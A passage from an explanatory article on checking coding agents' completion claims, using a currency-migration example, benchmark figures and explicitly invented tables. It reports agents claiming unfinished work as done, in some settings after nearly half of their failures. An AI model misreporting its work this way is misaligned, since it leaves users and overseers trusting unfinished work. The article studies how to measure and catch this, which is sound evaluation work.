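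A second agent that reads the code before writing its tests may make the same assumption. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a separate tester helps only if it doesn't inherit the builder's reading of the task, for example from the builder's code or explanations. Even with separate contexts, two copies of one model may share a blind spot. The refund test in each currency would catch the fault because its expected result comes from what the customer paid.

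Using a different model helps less reliably than one might expect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that agents had written separately for the same task, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Changing the agent, model or programming language didn't guarantee that the programs would fail on different inputs.

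*When Does a Second Model Help?* tested reviews by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

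Adding checks also makes it more likely that finished work will be rejected. If each of four checks passes 95% of finished work and their errors are independent, only 81% passes all four. The team would send nearly one in five finished migrations back to the agent, which might then break them.

### False completion over many tasks

The procedure so far gives a verdict on one migration. To find out how far to trust an agent's completion claims in general, a team has to apply the procedure to many tasks, including those the agent doesn't claim to have finished. Here are invented results for 200 tasks:

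| | Finished | Unfinished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claims completion | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Agent doesn't claim completion | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

Of the 160 completion claims, 48 (30%) are false. A user who is told that the work is done needs this figure. The same 48 claims cover 59% of the 82 unfinished tasks, which measures how often the agent claims to have finished when it hasn't.

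The two rates can change independently. Suppose the agent gets 200 easier tasks and finishes 180 of them, while its reporting habits stay the same. It claims completion for about 171 of the finished tasks and 12 of the 20 unfinished ones. Only 7% of its claims are now false, although it still reports 59% of its unfinished tasks as done.

Results from *CodeActionBench* show the same difference between real agents. Each of its three agents made 75 attempts at robot tasks, and the published rates imply these counts:

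| Agent | Finished tasks | Completion claims | False claims | Share of claims that are false | Share of failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 57 | 3 | 5% | 15% |
| B | 37 | 49 | 13 | 27% | 34% |
| C | 34 | 41 | 11 | 27% | 27% |

B's completion claims are as likely to be false as C's, but B claims success after a larger share of its failures. A fuller table would separately list attempts that ended at a budget limit, because an agent that runs out of budget hasn't reported failure.

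In Advani's data, the environment also seems to affect how often agents falsely claim success. In simulated airline and retail service, 45% to 48% of failures ended with a false claim of success. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% did. The tasks also differed, so the customer's checking may not explain the whole difference.

The six tasks that the agent finished without claiming completion matter less to safety, but this error wastes work. It can also be common. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a model controlling a simulated robot reached its goal in 399 episodes but did not report this in 201 of them.

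### Repeated runs and clean records

An agent may finish a migration in one run and fail at it in the next. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) found that about 9% of task outcomes changed between identical runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A team should therefore run each task several times and report both the average success rate and the share of tasks that succeed on every run.

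Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which would succeed three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or 42%. This assumes every task is equally hard. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the others, its average is still 75%, but it succeeds three times in a row on 56% of tasks. Measuring the actual rate therefore requires running each task repeatedly.

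Repeating the same tasks doesn't replace testing different ones. Ten runs of one migration provide good evidence about that migration but little about the next one. If an agent's result on each task never changed, 200 runs across 20 tasks would provide no more information than one run of each task.

A clean record can also hide a substantial failure rate. Suppose that a team tests 60 different tasks and finds no false completion. If the true rate per task is r and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)⁶⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the data still allow at 95% confidence:

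r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a rate above 1%, the team would need 299 trials without a failure. One failure in 60 trials would raise the limit from 4.9% to nearly 8%.

The limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample, so 60 clean trials on small bug fixes would reveal little about six-hour migrations. It also assumes that the checks catch every false completion. If they catch 90% of them, the limit after 60 clean trials rises to 5.4%.

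### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary context length and task length separately while counting false completion claims. The migration could provide such a test. Like the database change in Peng and colleagues' example, it has four dependent stages: the database, the code that reads and writes it, the interface for other programs, and the website. The agent would do a single stage in some runs and all four in a row in others.

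Before starting, the agent would receive either 10,000 or 400,000 tokens of history from an unrelated project. If the four stages added about 40,000 tokens, the two conditions would still differ greatly in length. The context window should be much larger than the total text, so that limited space doesn't cause the harness to compact the text or the model to rush. Each stage should have the same time and token budgets in every condition.

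Every run of a stage would also have to begin from the same saved, correct version of the code. In the four-stage runs, the experimenters would ask the agent whether the stage was finished, score its work with hidden tests, and then install the correct version before the next stage. They would tell the agent about the replacement, since its history would otherwise describe code that no longer exists. Without the replacement, the agent's own earlier faults could hide any effect of the text, as ChainSWE's results suggest.

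The next table gives one possible set of results. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Earlier text (tokens) | Success | Unfinished stages claimed as done |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 10,000 | 90% | 40% |
| One stage | 400,000 | 85% | 60% |
| Four stages | 10,000 | 66% | 40% |
| Four stages | 400,000 | 52% | 60% |

These results would mean that the text harms both the work and the agent's judgement of it. The longer task would reduce success only because errors compound, since 0.90⁴ is 66% and 0.85⁴ is 52%. If success in the last row were 30% instead, the long text would do more harm in a long task than in a short one, and the horizon residual for that condition would be positive. If the text changed only the last column, clearing the context would make the agent's completion claims more reliable but wouldn't improve its work.

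The experimenters have to assign the conditions themselves. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark, SWE-Marathon, in which none of the 71 runs that compacted their context passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but compaction may be more common in runs that are already going badly.

A simple comparison needs about 680 single-stage runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. At 40 model calls per run, the long-text condition would process about 11 billion tokens. Most of these would be repeated text, for which providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less. Even with 680 runs, the short-text condition would produce only about 68 failures, so the 40% rate of false claims would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Harder stages would produce more failures to study.

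Some precautions from Yang and colleagues' Huawei study of added and removed text would help here. They fixed their hypotheses before the runs, compared conditions on the same tasks and repeated important tests on new ones. They also found that conditions running side by side could reuse each other's stored computation. After they corrected for this, their estimate of the extra cost of adding relevant code rose from 8% to 36%.

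The hidden tests must be accurate enough to reveal a five-point difference. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with purpose-written tests in 1.4% of runs and with tests taken from the original code changes in 32.4%. Errors at the higher rate could easily hide a difference that small.

### Cost, vague requests and late faults

The full procedure would be excessive for a script that somebody will use once. In the invented example above, outside tests that share few blind spots with the agent's own check catch 270 unfinished migrations per 1,000. If those tests cost $200 per migration, they are worth running when accepting an unfinished migration costs more than about $740. Tests that share most of the agent's blind spots catch only 120, so the threshold rises to about $1,670. Both figures leave out the cost of rejecting finished work. Much of the expense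 comes with the first use, because a team can run the same tests on later migrations. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures.

Testing can't settle what a vague request means. The developer asked for whole cents but didn't mention yen, and two sensible people might store yen amounts differently. The team can ask if it notices this beforehand, but otherwise it should record the point as undecided instead of counting it as a failure by the agent. Undecided cases may be common, as they were in Wang and colleagues' audit of patches. To find them before the work starts, the team can have two people judge a few imagined results and then rewrite any criterion on which they disagree.

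Other faults appear only with time. The migration could pass every test in June even though a tax report that runs every January still reads the old totals. The team can run yearly jobs on a copy of the data with the date moved forward. It can also keep the old totals for a year and watch the live shop for refunds that don't match payments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing test results with what happens later in use, though it warns that these outcomes arrive slowly and that rare failures are hard to measure. The team could also check whether the migration has made the code harder to change by having a fresh agent add the same small feature to the old and new versions and comparing the results.

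For these reasons, the final record should be narrower than "finished". It could state that a particular version met the six criteria on a copy of the data from 1 June, that the same version is running in the shop, and that the January tax report has not yet been checked.
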